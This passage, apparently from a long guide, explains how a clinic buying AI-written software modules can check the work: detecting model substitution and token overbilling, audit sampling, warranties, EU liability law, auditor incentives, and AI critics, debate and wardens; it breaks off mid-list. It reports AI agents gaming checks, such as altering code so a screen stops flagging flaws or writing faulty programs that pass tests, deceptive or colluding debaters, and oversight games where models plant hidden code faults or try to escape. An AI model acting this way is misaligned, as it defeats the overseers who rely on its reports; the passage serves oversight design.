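The supplier can also skimp without the agent's involvement. It may sell access to one model but answer some requests with a smaller one, or with a compressed copy that stores the model's numbers less precisely. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (Cai, Shi and colleagues, 2025) examines ways for a customer to detect such substitutions.

| Test | What the customer does | Result |
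|---|---|---|
| Writing style | Trains a classifier on text from known models | About 50% correct for compressed copies, which is chance |
| Identity | Asks the model what it is | At best the model names its family, and a hidden instruction can usually change the answer |
| Sample comparison | Compares many answers with those of a trusted copy | No better than the false-alarm rate when a fifth of the answers come from a compressed copy |
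| Exam questions | Compares the score with the published one | A compressed copy of Llama 3 70B scored 77.8% instead of 78.2% on one exam |
| Token probabilities | Compares the probabilities the model gave to each piece of text | The strongest of these tests, but small differences also arise from hardware and software |

The writing-style test works much better for cruder substitutions. Cai and colleagues cite earlier results of about 98% accuracy in telling different models apart and about 80% in telling larger from smaller models of the same series. But a dishonest supplier can recognise well-known test questions and send only those to the right model, so the manager should take test requests from her ordinary work.

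To compare token probabilities, a customer needs a supplier that reveals them and a trusted copy of the model, which customers can't get for most commercial models. Looking for identical answers doesn't work either, because even with random variation switched off, answers from different services never exactly matched those from a local copy.

A more robust method uses chips that can certify which software and model they are running. In a test by Cai and colleagues, this method reduced a server's output by about 3% when the server was busy and by 15% when it handled one request at a time. The supplier has to agree to the method, and the customer has to trust the chip maker.

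Newer tests are designed to accuse fewer honest suppliers. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) reports flagging 78% of cases where the supplier used a different underlying model, and 8% of cases where it had only slightly changed the setting that controls randomness. If one supplier in ten substituted models and all the honest ones had made such a change, only about half of the flagged suppliers would be guilty. *API-TAIL* (2026) deals with suppliers that substitute only some answers, and sets a 10% limit on false alarms for every honest service it tests. With error rates like these, a flag justifies asking the supplier for its records, but not penalizing it.

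None of these tests measures security. A compressed copy with the same exam score may not write equally secure code, and even the right model can leave out checks.

### Billing for text the customer can't see

Many suppliers charge by the token, a unit of text that may be a word or part of one. *Is Your LLM Overcharging You?* (Artola Velasco, Tsirtsis and colleagues, 2025) points out that the same text can be split into tokens in several ways. A model might produce "Damascus" as two tokens ("Dam" and "ascus"), but the supplier could bill for four ("Da", "ma", "s" and "cus"), and the customer would see the same word.

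If suppliers had to reveal the probabilities behind each token, customers could challenge implausible ways of splitting the text into tokens. Artola Velasco and colleagues show that finding the longest split that still looks plausible is computationally hard, but their shortcut still finds plausible splits that profit the supplier. They prove that suppliers lose the motive to misreport only if the price is proportional to the number of characters, which customers can count themselves.

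That remedy does not cover hidden reasoning, the text that many models produce before they answer. Customers typically pay for this text but see only a summary. One request in *Predictive Auditing of Hidden Tokens in LLM APIs via Reasoning Length Estimation* (2025) used 2,624 reasoning tokens. *Invisible Tokens, Visible Bills* (2025) distinguishes a supplier that reports tokens the model never produced from one that pads the reasoning with useless text. An accurate count reveals only the false report, so an auditor also has to check whether the reasoning contributed to the answer.

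Researchers have proposed several audits. *Auditing Pay-Per-Token in Large Language Models* (2025) uses a statistical test that accumulates evidence of misreporting over a series of answers. *CoIn* (2025) has a trusted third party verify the hidden tokens for the customer. But *Token Inflation* (2026) finds that suppliers can defeat audits that rely on evidence the suppliers provide.

The clinic's flat fee avoids this problem, though it rewards skimping. If the supplier is a deployer that pays another company by the token, it may itself be overcharged and do fewer checks to try to recover the cost.

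### The value of future business

A supplier that expects more orders has something to lose even without a penalty clause. Iyidogan and Ozkes (2025), in *Agentic AI and Hallucinations*, model firms that buy answers from AI models, check them and resell them. Customers can't see how much checking a firm does, but they notice a false answer and leave for good. A firm keeps checking only if

cost of checking ≤ δ × reduction in the chance of an error × value of the customer's future business

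where δ, a number below 1, is the weight the firm gives to the next period compared with the present one. If δ is zero, nobody checks.

A supplier that sells at cost loses nothing if the customer leaves, so the price must exceed the supplier's costs for the threat of leaving to work. Suppose that δ is 0.95, an AI model's answer costs 0.05, and checks costing 0.125 reduce the error rate from 20% to 10%. With the other figures in Iyidogan and Ozkes's numerical example, the supplier has to charge at least 0.36, about twice its total cost. An unusually low price is therefore a reason for the manager to worry. In Iyidogan and Ozkes's model, suppliers also check more when errors would badly hurt more of their customers. If the clinic is the supplier's only medical customer, the clinic can't count on as much checking as a supplier to hospitals would do.

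The model depends on customers noticing errors. The clinic's supplier saves $20,000 by skimping on all 400 modules and earns $20 on each module it does carefully, or $8,000 per order. If the manager had a 50% chance of finding out about the skimping and leaving, the prospect of losing five future orders would be enough to deter the supplier, ignoring any discount for delay. If she had a 1% chance, it would take 250 orders.

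### Warranties and insurance

A warranty can show that a supplier is careful, because it costs a careless one more. *Insuring the Fallback* (Bauer, 2026) develops this idea for professional firms whose staff are supposed to catch an AI system's errors. Suppose 10% of the modules are flawed before the supplier's staff check them, and the clinic can prove half of the flaws that remain. The supplier promises to pay $5,000 for each proven flaw. This promise costs the supplier an average of $50 per module if its staff catch 80% of flaws, and $200 if they catch 20%. An extra charge of $100 per module would therefore make the promise profitable only for the careful supplier.

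If an insurer pays 90% of the claims and charges every supplier the same premium, the difference between the two falls from $150 to $15. The warranty then shows little about either supplier. Bauer proves more generally that an insurer who doesn't inspect its customers doesn't widen the range of jobs for which a given promise can separate competent suppliers from the rest. The manager should ask whether the insurer examines the supplier's security checks and how much of each claim the supplier pays.

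Bauer's model is purely theoretical, and it assumes that customers can prove some of the failures. If the clinic could prove only 1% of them, the promise would cost a careless supplier $3 more per module than it would cost a careful one. She should also read any policy's exclusions, because Bauer reports that some general liability policies began excluding generative AI in January 2026, while insurers also introduced policies written specifically for AI.

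### What the law adds

The European Commission proposed a directive on AI liability in 2022 and formally withdrew it in the second half of 2025 (Micallef Grimaud, 2026, *The EU's Approach To AI Liability*). The main change at EU level is now the revised Product Liability Directive, which covers software, including AI systems and cloud services. Member states must put it into national law by 9 December 2026, and it applies to products that reach the market after that date.

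An injured person must prove that the product was defective and caused the damage, but not that the supplier was careless. *Defective By Design* (Cutajar, 2026) explains that a court can order the supplier to disclose relevant evidence if the claim is plausible. If the supplier refuses, the court presumes that the product was defective. Legal 500's *Your Software Is About To Become A “Product”* (2026) adds that weak cybersecurity can count as a defect, and that a supplier remains liable if a hacker exploits it.

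These rules make faults easier to prove, but they protect the clinic less than they appear to. Only natural persons can claim, so a clinic that is a company cannot. Its patients could claim for injury and for the destruction or corruption of private data. Eversheds Sutherland's *Same Rules; Different Routes* (2026) notes that injury includes medically recognised psychological harm. A leak that leaves the data intact may not qualify unless it causes such harm. A patient also has to know about the leak before suing.

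It is also unclear whether custom modules written by an agent count as a product. Legal 500 says bare source code doesn't, and Matheson's *The New EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) says services generally fall outside the rules. The manager would need a lawyer's advice on this.

She would also have to check the law in her own country. According to Mondaq's *The Revised EU Product Liability Directive*, only Hungary had adopted its version of the directive by June 2026, and the drafts elsewhere differed. On 4 December, Matheson reported that Ireland had not published a draft, but that the responsible department expected to meet the deadline. In the United Kingdom, the Law Commission is consulting until January 2027 on whether to treat software and AI as products, and expects to report late in 2027.

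Under agency law in common-law countries, someone who acts for a client, such as a broker, generally has to pass on information that matters to the client's decisions. This duty binds people and companies, not software, and a company that sells an AI agent isn't necessarily its customer's agent in the legal sense. The manager should therefore write the duty into her contract. Besides giving notice of a change of model, the supplier would have to report every skipped or failed security check and every flaw it discovers after delivery. A failure to report is easier to prove than poor security, because the supplier's own records may show that it knew. But the duty would not reveal flaws the supplier doesn't know about.

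## Sampling the work for specialist audit

Even a supplier that reports every flaw it finds can't report the ones it missed, so the clinic manager needs a specialist to look for them. The specialist's review costs $200 per module, so she will want to send as few modules as she safely can. From a small random sample, she can estimate roughly how many modules are flawed, and sampling can deter skimping if the penalty is large enough. But the specialist can catch flaws only in the sampled modules.

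### Drawing the sample

1. Before delivery, the manager and the specialist write down what counts as a fault, with examples. A page that opens a patient's record without a login is a fault, and an untidy layout isn't. A second specialist then applies the definition to ten of the agent's earlier modules. If the two specialists keep disagreeing, the definition is probably ambiguous. Goldfarb and colleagues revise their grading standards when that happens.
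2. The supplier delivers all 400 modules, and the manager stores a copy that nobody can alter.
3. She numbers the modules and lets a random number generator choose. If she drew the sample before delivery and the supplier found out, it could be careful with those modules alone. She shouldn't choose by eye, because a sample of modules that look odd to her says little about the rest.
4. She draws a larger share of the modules in which a flaw would be expensive.
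5. She doesn't tell the supplier which modules she drew until the specialist has finished. If the specialist has questions for the supplier, she passes them on together with similar questions about other modules.
6. She extends the audit if the specialist finds faults, following a rule that she fixed beforehand.

Because of the fourth step, she can't estimate the overall fault rate by adding up the results. Suppose 40 of the 400 modules handle patient records, and she sends the specialist all of those and 40 of the others. The specialist finds faults in 6 of the first group and 2 of the second. Each module checked in the second group represents nine, so her best estimate for the whole order is 6 + (2 × 9) = 24 faulty modules, or 6%. Adding up the results would give 8 in 80, or 10%.

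### What a clean sample rules out

Let p be the share of modules that are flawed and d the share of flaws that the specialist catches. Each module in the sample then reveals a flaw with probability p × d, and n modules all come back clean with probability (1 − p × d)ⁿ. To rule out a flaw rate of p with 95% confidence, the manager needs this probability to be 5% or less:

n ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p × d)

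This comes to roughly 3 / (p × d).

| Flaw rate to rule out | Clean modules needed if the specialist catches everything | If the specialist catches 80% |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | 36 |
| 5% | 59 | 74 |
| 1% | 299 | 373 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 3,744 |

The formula assumes a very large order. In an order of 400 modules, a specialist who catches every flaw needs only about 55 clean modules to rule out a flaw rate of 5%, and about 210 to rule out 1%. If the specialist rules out only 5%, the order could still contain almost 20 flawed modules.

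Rejecting the order after a single fault would be harsh, because a sample of 74 would turn up a fault 45% of the time even if only 1% of the modules were flawed. The manager could instead extend the sample to 117 modules after one fault, and accept the order if the additional 43 are clean. This would raise her chance of accepting an order with 5% of its modules flawed from 5% to about 7.5%.

In her own order, where 10% of the modules are flawed, a sample of 74 would reveal about six faults, and only about one such sample in 500 would reveal none. She can also use each fault to find others like it. If one module opens records without a login, a programmer can search all 400 for the same omission, which would cost much less than a full audit.

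### Rare faults that would be catastrophic

Suppose a single module would let an attacker delete every patient record. A sample of 74 has an 18.5% chance of including that module, and the specialist recognises the flaw in 80% of the cases where it is included, so the audit misses it about 85% of the time. If the manager initially put the chance of such a module at 10%, a clean audit should lower her estimate only to about 8.6%.

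A larger sample has limited benefit. To show that fewer than one module in a thousand has such a flaw, she would need 3,744 clean modules, more than nine times the 400 she ordered. Even a specialist who examined all 400 would have a 20% chance of missing such a flaw.

The manager therefore has to work out which modules could do that much damage and have the specialist examine every one. A second specialist would reduce the chance of a miss to 4% if the two made independent mistakes, though both may well miss a flaw that is hard to spot. The manager can also have a programmer set up the system so that no single module can delete all the records.

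### When an audit pays for itself

For ordinary flaws, an examination is worth its fee if

flawed share × specialist's catch rate × cost of a flaw > fee

If the specialist catches 80% of flawed modules, each missed flaw costs $5,000 and each audit costs $200, auditing saves money as long as more than 5% of the modules are flawed. At 10%, auditing all 400 prevents $160,000 of damage for $80,000 in fees, a net gain of $80,000. So if the specialist finds six faults in a sample of 74, the manager should have the rest examined, while a clean sample suggests that she can stop.

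She can do better if she knows where flaws would be expensive. Suppose a flaw costs $32,000 in the 40 modules that handle patient records and $2,000 in the other 360, so the average is still $5,000. Examining a records module prevents $2,560 of damage on average, and examining any other module prevents $160, less than the fee. Auditing only the 40 records modules nets $94,400. She should still draw a few of the others at random, because her 10% figure for them may be wrong and because a supplier that knew she never checked them could skimp on them.

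A cheap screen can also save fees by selecting which modules the specialist examines. The screen might be a program that searches for known security mistakes, or another AI system. Suppose it flags 75% of the flawed modules (30) and 20% of the sound ones (72). The specialist examines these 102 for $20,400 and catches 24 flaws, for a net gain of $99,600. Only 3.4% of the unflagged modules are flawed, so examining them would cost more than it saved. The screen is worth using instead of a full audit if it costs less than $49 per module, although it leaves 16 flaws in the order rather than 8.

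These gains disappear if the agent learns to pass the screen, which could happen if the supplier trains it on past results or if it runs the same program before delivery. The clinic benefits if the agent removes the flaws that the program finds. But the agent may only change the code so that the program no longer detects them, much as Wen and colleagues' model learned to write faulty programs that passed people's tests.

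| Modules the specialist examines | Number | Flaws caught | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 400 | 32 | $80,000 |
| Flagged, if the screen flags 75% of flaws | 102 | 24 | $99,600 |
| Flagged, if it flags 20% of flaws | 80 | 6.4 | $16,000 |
| Flagged, if it flags no flaws | 72 | 0 | −$14,400 |

Once the screen flags less than about 62% of flaws, the manager would do better to audit everything. But she may not notice, because the specialist reports fewer faults among the flagged modules, which looks like an improvement in the agent's work.

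She can tell the difference by having the specialist examine 50 unflagged modules chosen at random. The specialist should find about one flaw if the screen works or the agent has really removed the flaws, and about five if the agent has learned to hide all its flaws. This check costs $10,000, or about $3,300 after subtracting the damage it prevents when the screen works.

### Writing audits into the contract

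Economists have studied random audits since the late 1970s, mainly for insurance claims, loans and tax returns. In their models, one side knows the truth and the other can pay to discover it. Auditing some reports at random can leave both sides better off than following a fixed rule about which reports to audit. In one model, the tax authority also does best if it rewards people whose reports prove true.

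A reward could help the manager if the contract limits the supplier's penalty to a refund of the $100 fee. Without a reward, she would have to audit 62.5% of the modules to deter skimping, at a cost of $50,000. If she also pays the supplier $400 for each audited module that proves clean, she needs to audit only 12.5%. The audits then cost $10,000 and the rewards at most $20,000.

By the same arithmetic, she could audit a single module and pay $24,900 if it is clean, for a total of $25,100. Garbuz, Procaccia and colleagues, in *Clause for Concern*, prove that whatever random audit a principal commits to, she can lower her expected cost by auditing less often and paying more, so there is no best contract. Saig, Garbuz and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Contracts for Cost-Effective AI Delegation*, point out that the payments would eventually exceed any real budget and would put off even a slightly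 risk-averse supplier.

They show that either of two restrictions restores a best contract. The first is that an audit may reduce the supplier's payment but never raise it. For the clinic, this rules out the reward and brings back the 62.5%. The second is that the principal can't commit to a rate of auditing, so she audits only if doing so is worthwhile for her at the time. Under either restriction, random audits never cost more than a fixed rule and sometimes cost less.

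The manager may also be tempted to skip audits. Suppose she receives a $500 penalty and avoids $5,000 of damage whenever the specialist finds a flaw. A $200 examination is then worthwhile only if the supplier skimps on at least 4.5% of the modules. If the threat of an audit has made the supplier careful, she will want to save the fee, and a supplier that expects this can go back to skimping. She can avoid the temptation by paying the specialist in advance.

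Both papers also study contracts in which the principal sees a cheap signal first and then decides whether to pay for a better one. Garbuz and colleagues use the example of compiling a program, which costs almost nothing, and then hiring a person to inspect it. In one of their cases, the cost of inspection uses up the principal's entire gain. Careful work costs the supplier 1 and is worth 2 to the principal, while careless work is free and worthless, and the cheap signal looks the same for both. If inspection costs 1, the principal pays 1 for it and 1 to the supplier, and has nothing left. The manager's tests are likewise a cheap signal that doesn't distinguish careful from careless work on security, since all 400 modules passed them.

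Saig and colleagues used published test results for OpenAI models to calculate what such contracts would be worth. In the question-answering case, the supplier chose between GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4o Mini and GPT-4o, and an answer was worth $2 to the user if people preferred it to a reference answer. The cheap first signal was whether the answer had more than 250 characters. Under the best contract, the user paid $0.03 for a long answer without inspecting it, but had a person compare each short answer with the reference and paid $0.47 if the person preferred the short answer. This gave the supplier a reason to use GPT-4o and left the user with $1.00 per answer, 14% more than under the best contract that didn't adapt to the first signal.

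Length was informative because GPT-4o Mini tended to write longer answers than the more expensive GPT-4o. A supplier could weaken that signal by telling the cheaper model to be brief, and the calculation doesn't account for this.

In the coding case, the supplier chose among six models, and the user saw the results of two tests before deciding whether to pay for eight more. When further testing was cheap, the user did best to pay for it after both early tests had succeeded. When it cost more, the user did better to pay for it after both had failed, probably because good models seldom fail both. At a still higher cost, further testing was not worthwhile. Among the combinations Saig and colleagues tried, three early tests and 17 further ones cost the user least.

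No supplier worked under any of these contracts, so the results show only what a purely profit-seeking supplier would do. They also cover only the supplier's choice of model, and a capable model can still leave out checks. The best contract can be very hard to compute when there are many possible actions and signals, but computing it is manageable when the supplier can choose from only a few models.

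### Making sure the auditor is careful

The specialist's work is itself a credence good, because the manager can't judge its quality even after receiving it. She pays $200 whether the specialist spends two hours on a module or ten minutes. A careless specialist is also more likely to report no flaws. If the specialist catches only 40% of flaws instead of 80%, a clean sample of 74 rules out flaw rates of 10% or more, rather than 5% or more.

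If she paid the specialist only for modules that turned out to be sound, the bonuses would be large, and larger still as the agent improved. Suppose a careful examination costs the specialist $150 more in time than a glance that catches nothing. If 10% of modules are flawed and care raises the chance that a module ends up sound from 90% to 98%, the bonus for each sound module would have to be at least $150 / 0.08, or $1,875, to make care worthwhile, and she would pay it on almost every module. If only 1% were flawed and care caught the same share of flaws, the bonus would have to be $18,750.

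*Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* (2026) proves more generally that if reviewers are paid only for the accuracy of the final work, the cost of keeping them attentive grows without limit as the AI system improves. Wharton's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder*, a summary of earlier research by Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon, says that some organisations may therefore sensibly prefer a less reliable system or do without human review. They benefit more from a system whose weak points people can predict, because reviewers then know where to look.

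Planted flaws are a cheaper solution, because the manager decides how many there are. Suppose one in ten of the modules she sends contains a planted flaw. She could pay $50 per module and $1,875 for each planted flaw the specialist finds. A careful specialist who finds 80% of them earns $200 per module on average, the same as before, and the bonus doesn't have to rise when the agent improves. The manager also has to pay for the planting and for the extra modules. The specialist must describe each flaw, since otherwise he or she could collect every bonus by rejecting every module.

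In *How Humans Help LLMs*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) studied a similar problem with annotators, who choose the better of two AI answers to give a company training data. They compared a bonus for reaching a target with pay that rises steadily with measured quality. Both leave the company worse off than if it could see quality directly. In their model, checking four times as many items cuts this loss to about a quarter when pay rises steadily, but only to a little under half with a bonus. This favours paying for each planted flaw found over paying a single bonus for finding, say, eight out of ten.

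Liu and colleagues also found that, on three of four sets of real comparisons, even an ideal expert would have to inspect between 100 and 500 items to tell careful annotators from careless ones reasonably well. The fourth set needed far fewer because most of its comparisons had a clear winner. A company that could afford so many expert inspections might as well have the experts do the annotating, but then someone would have to check the experts.

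Their alternative is to give the annotator some items twice. An attentive annotator mostly repeats the earlier answer, while one who guesses repeats it half the time. If an attentive person repeats 95% of answers, one who guesses on a fifth of the items repeats 86%. That drop may be much easier to detect than a drop in agreement with an expert, because two attentive people can prefer different answers.

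The manager could send the specialist a few modules again some weeks later, under new file names. Inconsistent verdicts would suggest carelessness or an unclear definition of a fault. Consistent verdicts could still be wrong, because a specialist who doesn't know about a certain kind of attack will overlook it both times. Giving the coding agent the same task repeatedly is also a weak test, because it may leave out the same check every time.

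The specialist may also pass the modules to an AI system and sign the result. Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi (2026), in *Delegation and Verification under AI*, model workers who choose between doing a task themselves and delegating it to AI, with or without checking the result. Workers can switch abruptly between these options, because a worker delegates everything once delegation is slightly better than working alone.

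A better AI system can sometimes lower the quality of work. Suppose a worker gets 75% of cases right and is poor at checking AI output. The worker values success 14 units more than failure, and doing the task takes effort equivalent to 1 unit. If the AI is right 65% of the time, delegating saves that effort but loses the worker an average of 14 × 0.10 = 1.4 units, so the worker does the task. If the AI improves to 70%, the average loss falls to 0.7 units, which is less than the effort saved. The worker then delegates without checking, and the success rate drops from 75% to 70%.

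Huang and colleagues show how to fit their model to data using the example of a clinician who read 38 chest X-rays with and without AI. The clinician fully matched the experts' findings in 45% of cases without AI and 40% with it, while the AI alone matched them in 37%. The clinician took about a third less time with AI. The differences in accuracy are only two or three cases, so they may be due to chance, and Huang and colleagues don't present them as a test of the model.

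In the model, rewarding visible checking makes workers check more. The manager could pay for a record of each attack the specialist tried and its result. She should still use planted flaws, because a specialist can fill the record with easy tests.

### When there aren't enough specialists

If one specialist needs two hours to examine a module carefully, auditing all 400 would take about 20 weeks, while auditing a sample of 74 would take less than four. The agent might write the next 400 modules in a few days.

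In *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026) argue that this imbalance makes rationing and sampling unavoidable, because companies can add AI agents much faster than people can become experts. They expect organisations to hire experts where failure is expensive for whoever deploys the system, as in health care and finance, and to use AI work unchecked where others bear the harm. They also expect the best experts to gather in a few large firms that can afford to guarantee results. Their argument is theoretical, and they don't measure how scarce such experts are.

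A shortage would raise the fee the manager pays. At $400 per module, auditing saves money only if more than 10% of the modules audited are flawed, so a full audit of her order would just break even. Auditing only the 102 flagged modules would still net $79,200. If the specialist didn't have time for all of those, the manager would have to start with the modules whose flaws could cost the most.

A principal who can't audit everyone may also want to change what she gives each party. *Optimal Allowance with Limited Auditing Capacity* (Brzustowski and Erlanson, 2024) studies a principal who can audit only some of the people she divides a resource among, all of whom want as much as possible. The best scheme combines targeted random audits with allocations that differ from the ideal ones. The parallel with a clinic is loose, but a clinic manager with three suppliers and enough specialist time to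 audit one might place smaller orders with each than she would if she could audit them all.

Reliance on AI could also reduce the future supply of specialists. Catalini and colleagues worry that beginners will no longer do the routine work through which people become experts. *The Institutional Window* (2026) discusses a related result about experts who already have the skill. In its basic model, experts learn only when they work on a case without decisive help from AI and the AI gets that case wrong. Their skill fades as they leave other cases to the AI. The share of cases they must work on without such help to keep their skill is

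γ / (φ × π + γ)

where π is the AI's failure rate, φ is how fast people learn from failures and γ is how fast they forget. If φ and γ are equal, the share is 91% when the AI fails in 10% of cases and 99% when it fails in 1%. For radiologists, the paper puts the share at more than nine in ten.

These figures depend heavily on the assumption that people learn nothing from checking correct work. If checking correct work taught them half as much as diagnosing a failure, the 99% would fall to about 66%. A specialist who audits randomly chosen modules sees mostly sound ones, so how quickly their skill would erode from auditing alone depends on how much checking sound modules teaches them compared with diagnosing failures. Nobody seems to have measured this for software security.

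### Turning a specialist's judgement into an AI grader

One response to the shortage is to write down how specialists judge and have an AI system apply their criteria. Goldfarb and colleagues did this for news reporting. To learn how senior experts judge, they showed the experts real AI answers and asked what they noticed, what they compared and what would have changed their minds. They then adjusted the AI grader until it matched other experts' ratings or stopped improving, without changing the written standards to suit it. They tested the grader on ratings they had not used for the adjustments.

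The F1 score measures the match, and is 1 if the grader finds every case of a given kind and raises no false alarms. The grader scored 0.81 on classifying sources by type, 0.97 on recognising state-controlled outlets and 0.86 on neutrality.

They also asked two AI coding agents, Claude Code and Codex, to devise their own ways of grading sources without the experts' standards. The calibrated grader also used Claude Code. In the table, 1 is perfect agreement with the experts and 0 is the agreement expected by chance.

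| Task | Calibrated grader | Claude Code alone | Codex alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identifying bad sources | 0.79 | 0.03 | 0.30 |
| Ranking sources by quality | 0.76 | 0.27 | 0.59 |
| Ranking whole answers by their sourcing | 0.37 | 0.14 | 0.16 |

This comparison favours the calibrated grader, because the agents had to guess what Forum AI's experts meant by a bad source and could revise their methods only once, without seeing any expert ratings. The low figure for whole answers matters more to someone who wants to use such a grader. The manager could use it to choose which modules to send to the specialist, but she shouldn't accept or reject a whole order based on its grade.

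Forum AI has not yet validated its grader for factual accuracy, which is closer to the clinic's problem than neutrality is. To check facts, the grader must identify each claim and compare it with outside evidence. A grader for code would likewise have to determine what a module does when someone attacks it.

Calibration also needs many specialist judgements. Goldfarb and colleagues used about 230 rated sources to adjust the source grader and about 150 to test it. Having a specialist examine 380 modules at $200 each would cost the clinic $76,000, nearly as much as auditing its whole order, and adding a second specialist would double that. A grader therefore makes sense for a supplier's independent auditor or a group of clinics that can reuse it, but hardly for a single order.

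Whoever runs the grader should keep its test cases secret, as Forum AI does, so suppliers can't train their systems on them. Forum AI also replaces about a third of its cases as the subject changes. In security, new kinds of attack would require new cases and more work from specialists, so the grader would save less of their time.

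## Using other AI systems as critics, debaters and second opinions

A grader calibrated to specialists' standards costs too much for one order, but the clinic manager can quickly and cheaply ask an ordinary AI system whether a module is safe. However, she can't judge the answer any better than she can judge the module. Researchers have tried several ways of arranging such exchanges so that a non-expert reaches the right conclusion more often than she would alone.

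### Four arrangements

| Arrangement | What the AI systems do | What the manager does |
|---|---|---|
| Consultancy | One adviser gives an answer, argues for it and replies to questions. | She asks questions until she has made up her mind, then accepts or rejects the answer. |
| Critique | A critic reads the module and lists its faults, with a reason for each. | She looks into each reported fault or passes it to someone who can. |
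| Debate | One system argues that the module is safe and another that it isn't. They answer each other over several rounds. | She reads the exchange and decides which side is right. |
| Warden | The agent works with her as usual. After each of its messages, another system reads the conversation and either warns her privately or stays silent. | She makes her own decision, with or without a warning. |

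A critic or a warden only has to draw the non-expert's attention to a problem, whereas in consultancy and debate she has to settle the question herself from what she reads.

### Questioning a single adviser

Anyone who asks a chatbot for advice and then questions it is using consultancy. Participants in Bowman and colleagues' study did this and became more accurate but also overconfident.

The main weakness is that the adviser controls what the manager sees. If its answer is wrong, its later replies may defend the same mistake. Its explanation may also not match how it reached the answer. *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (Zhang, Foster and Sedoc, 2026) cites research in which models' step-by-step reasoning left out factors that had biased their answers. It also cites a fact-checking study in which a model's explanations made people faster but led them to accept wrong answers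 that sounded convincing.

Michael et al. (2023), Khan et al. (2024) and Kenton et al. (2024) compared consultancy with debate. Some of the judges were people and others were language models. Zhang et al. report that judges were less accurate under consultancy than under debate when the consultant had to argue for the wrong answer half the time. When Michael et al. tested consultancy between people, many of the judges' mistakes arose because the consultant obscured the relevant evidence.

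The experiments are a harsh test because the adviser is wrong half the time. If the manager's adviser is right nine times in ten, she will be right just as often by always believing it, and a debate may not improve on that. The experiments matter for the remaining cases, when the adviser is wrong and she needs some way to notice.

### Why debate should favour the truth

In 2018, Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed debate between AI systems. The method relies on the judge needing to check only a small part of a long argument.

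Suppose the case for the clinic's login system being safe takes 1,000 steps, one of which is false. The manager can't check them all, but the opposing system can divide them into ten parts, name the part with the mistake, and divide that part again. After three rounds, the two sides disagree about a single step, such as "nobody can open this page without a password", which the manager can test herself in a browser. If all the steps are true and the opposing system attacks the argument anyway, it ends up disputing a step that she can see is right. Honest debaters therefore have an advantage, even if they are no more eloquent than dishonest ones.

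The argument can fail in several ways:

- The last step may still need a specialist. The manager can test whether a page asks for a password, but not whether an encryption method resists known attacks.
- The argument may not divide cleanly. Two modules can each be safe alone and unsafe together, so she would have to understand the whole system to see the flaw.
- A dishonest debater may build an argument whose false step neither side can find. The opponent may have good reason to think the conclusion false and still have to guess where the mistake is. A random guess is right once in 1,000 times. Otherwise the manager examines a sound step and sides with the wrong debater.
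- The two systems may cooperate to deceive her, or one side of the question may simply be easier to argue.

Prover-estimator debate, which Jonah Brown-Cohen and colleagues proposed in 2025, addresses arguments that hide false steps. One system, the prover, splits its claim into smaller ones. The other, the estimator, only has to estimate how likely each one is to be true, so it can express doubt without finding the mistake. If it gives each of 1,000 independent steps a 99.9% chance of being true, the chance that all of them are true is only 37%. The protocol doesn't protect against every such argument. Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, describe the work as analyzing when such debates remain reliable. The manager would still have to judge the small claims at the end.

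### Overseers that are weaker than the agent

The critic or judge may be an AI system less capable than the agent. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, measured how much this matters by having language models play four games in which one side tries to defeat the other's oversight. They rated the players in each game with the Elo system from chess, in which a player rated 400 points below its opponent should win about one match in 11.

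Engels and colleagues fitted lines relating each model's skill at a game to its general ability, which they took from a public ranking of chatbots. They then estimated how often oversight would succeed if the overseen system's general rating were 400 points higher than the overseer's. Their estimates allow for a chain in which each model oversees a slightly stronger one, if a chain would make success more likely.

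| Game | The overseer's task | Estimated success |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | Choose the right answer after three rounds of argument | 51.7% |
| Mafia | Work out which of six players is secretly eliminating the others | 13.5% |
| Hidden code | Notice a hidden fault in a short program | 10.0% |
| War game | Stop an AI system from escaping in a role-played story | 9.4% |

Debate's lead means little because the judge chooses between two answers and would be right half the time by guessing, whereas an overseer acting at random in the other games would almost never succeed.

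More encouragingly, stronger judges did better in debates on three of the four sets of questions, while stronger debaters were no better at misleading them. On the fourth set, neither judges nor debaters improved much with ability. A strong judge may therefore be worth having even against a very persuasive debater. The judges were all language models, though, so the experiment doesn't show how well a clinic manager would do.

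The hidden-code game is closest to her problem. One model had to add a fault to a program so that it still passed its tests but gave a wrong result for one chosen input. A second model then inspected the code without its comments. More capable attackers won more often, and greater capability helped attackers more than it helped inspectors. This was because more capable attackers more often managed to write a fault that worked. Their working faults were no harder to spot than those of less capable models.

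These faults had little in common with subtle security flaws. Engels and colleagues note that the faults were often obvious to people, and that real attacks can involve several files. The models also attacked because they were instructed to.

### Critics that report faults that aren't there

A critic gives the manager something more specific to check than a yes or no. Zhang and colleagues cite research from 2022 in which a model's critiques helped people find flaws they would otherwise have missed. In 2024 McAleese and colleagues at OpenAI trained a model to find mistakes in code written by other models, but it also reported mistakes that didn't exist.

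False reports are a serious problem for someone who can't tell them from real ones. Suppose a critic flags the same 102 modules as the cheap screen did earlier, of which 72 are sound. If the manager asks the agent to repair all 102, and 5% of needless repairs introduce a new flaw, she ends up with about four new flaws, which together cause $18,000 in damage. That may be acceptable if the repairs also remove the 30 real flaws. But she couldn't tell whether they had, because the agent could change the code just enough that the critic stops flagging it, without fixing the flaw.

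She can ask the critic to show each fault in a way she can check, for example by opening a patient's record without a password. The critic may still be right about faults it can't show this way, so she should send those reports to the specialist rather than ignore them.

When a critic finds no faults, the result is also hard to interpret. Zhang and colleagues ran simulations in which one model answered difficult exam questions and another challenged its answers. With some pairs of models, the answers that survived unrevised were more accurate than the rest, but with others they weren't. In two further tests, the challenging model rejected most of the wrong answers that the other model had been told to defend. The manager therefore shouldn't assume that a module is safe because a critic found nothing, unless she has tested that critic on that agent's work. Asking the agent to criticise itself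 is an even weaker check, because researchers haven't shown that models can reliably correct themselves without outside feedback, as Zhang and colleagues note.

### A private warning

The newest arrangement with evidence from human users is the warden. Wachowiak, Blain and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Wardens*, tested it on 120 people, each of whom made four decisions with the help of an AI system:

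- which of two candidates to hire;
- how much access to their files to give a coding agent;
- whether to present a bold or a safe strategy to a company's board;
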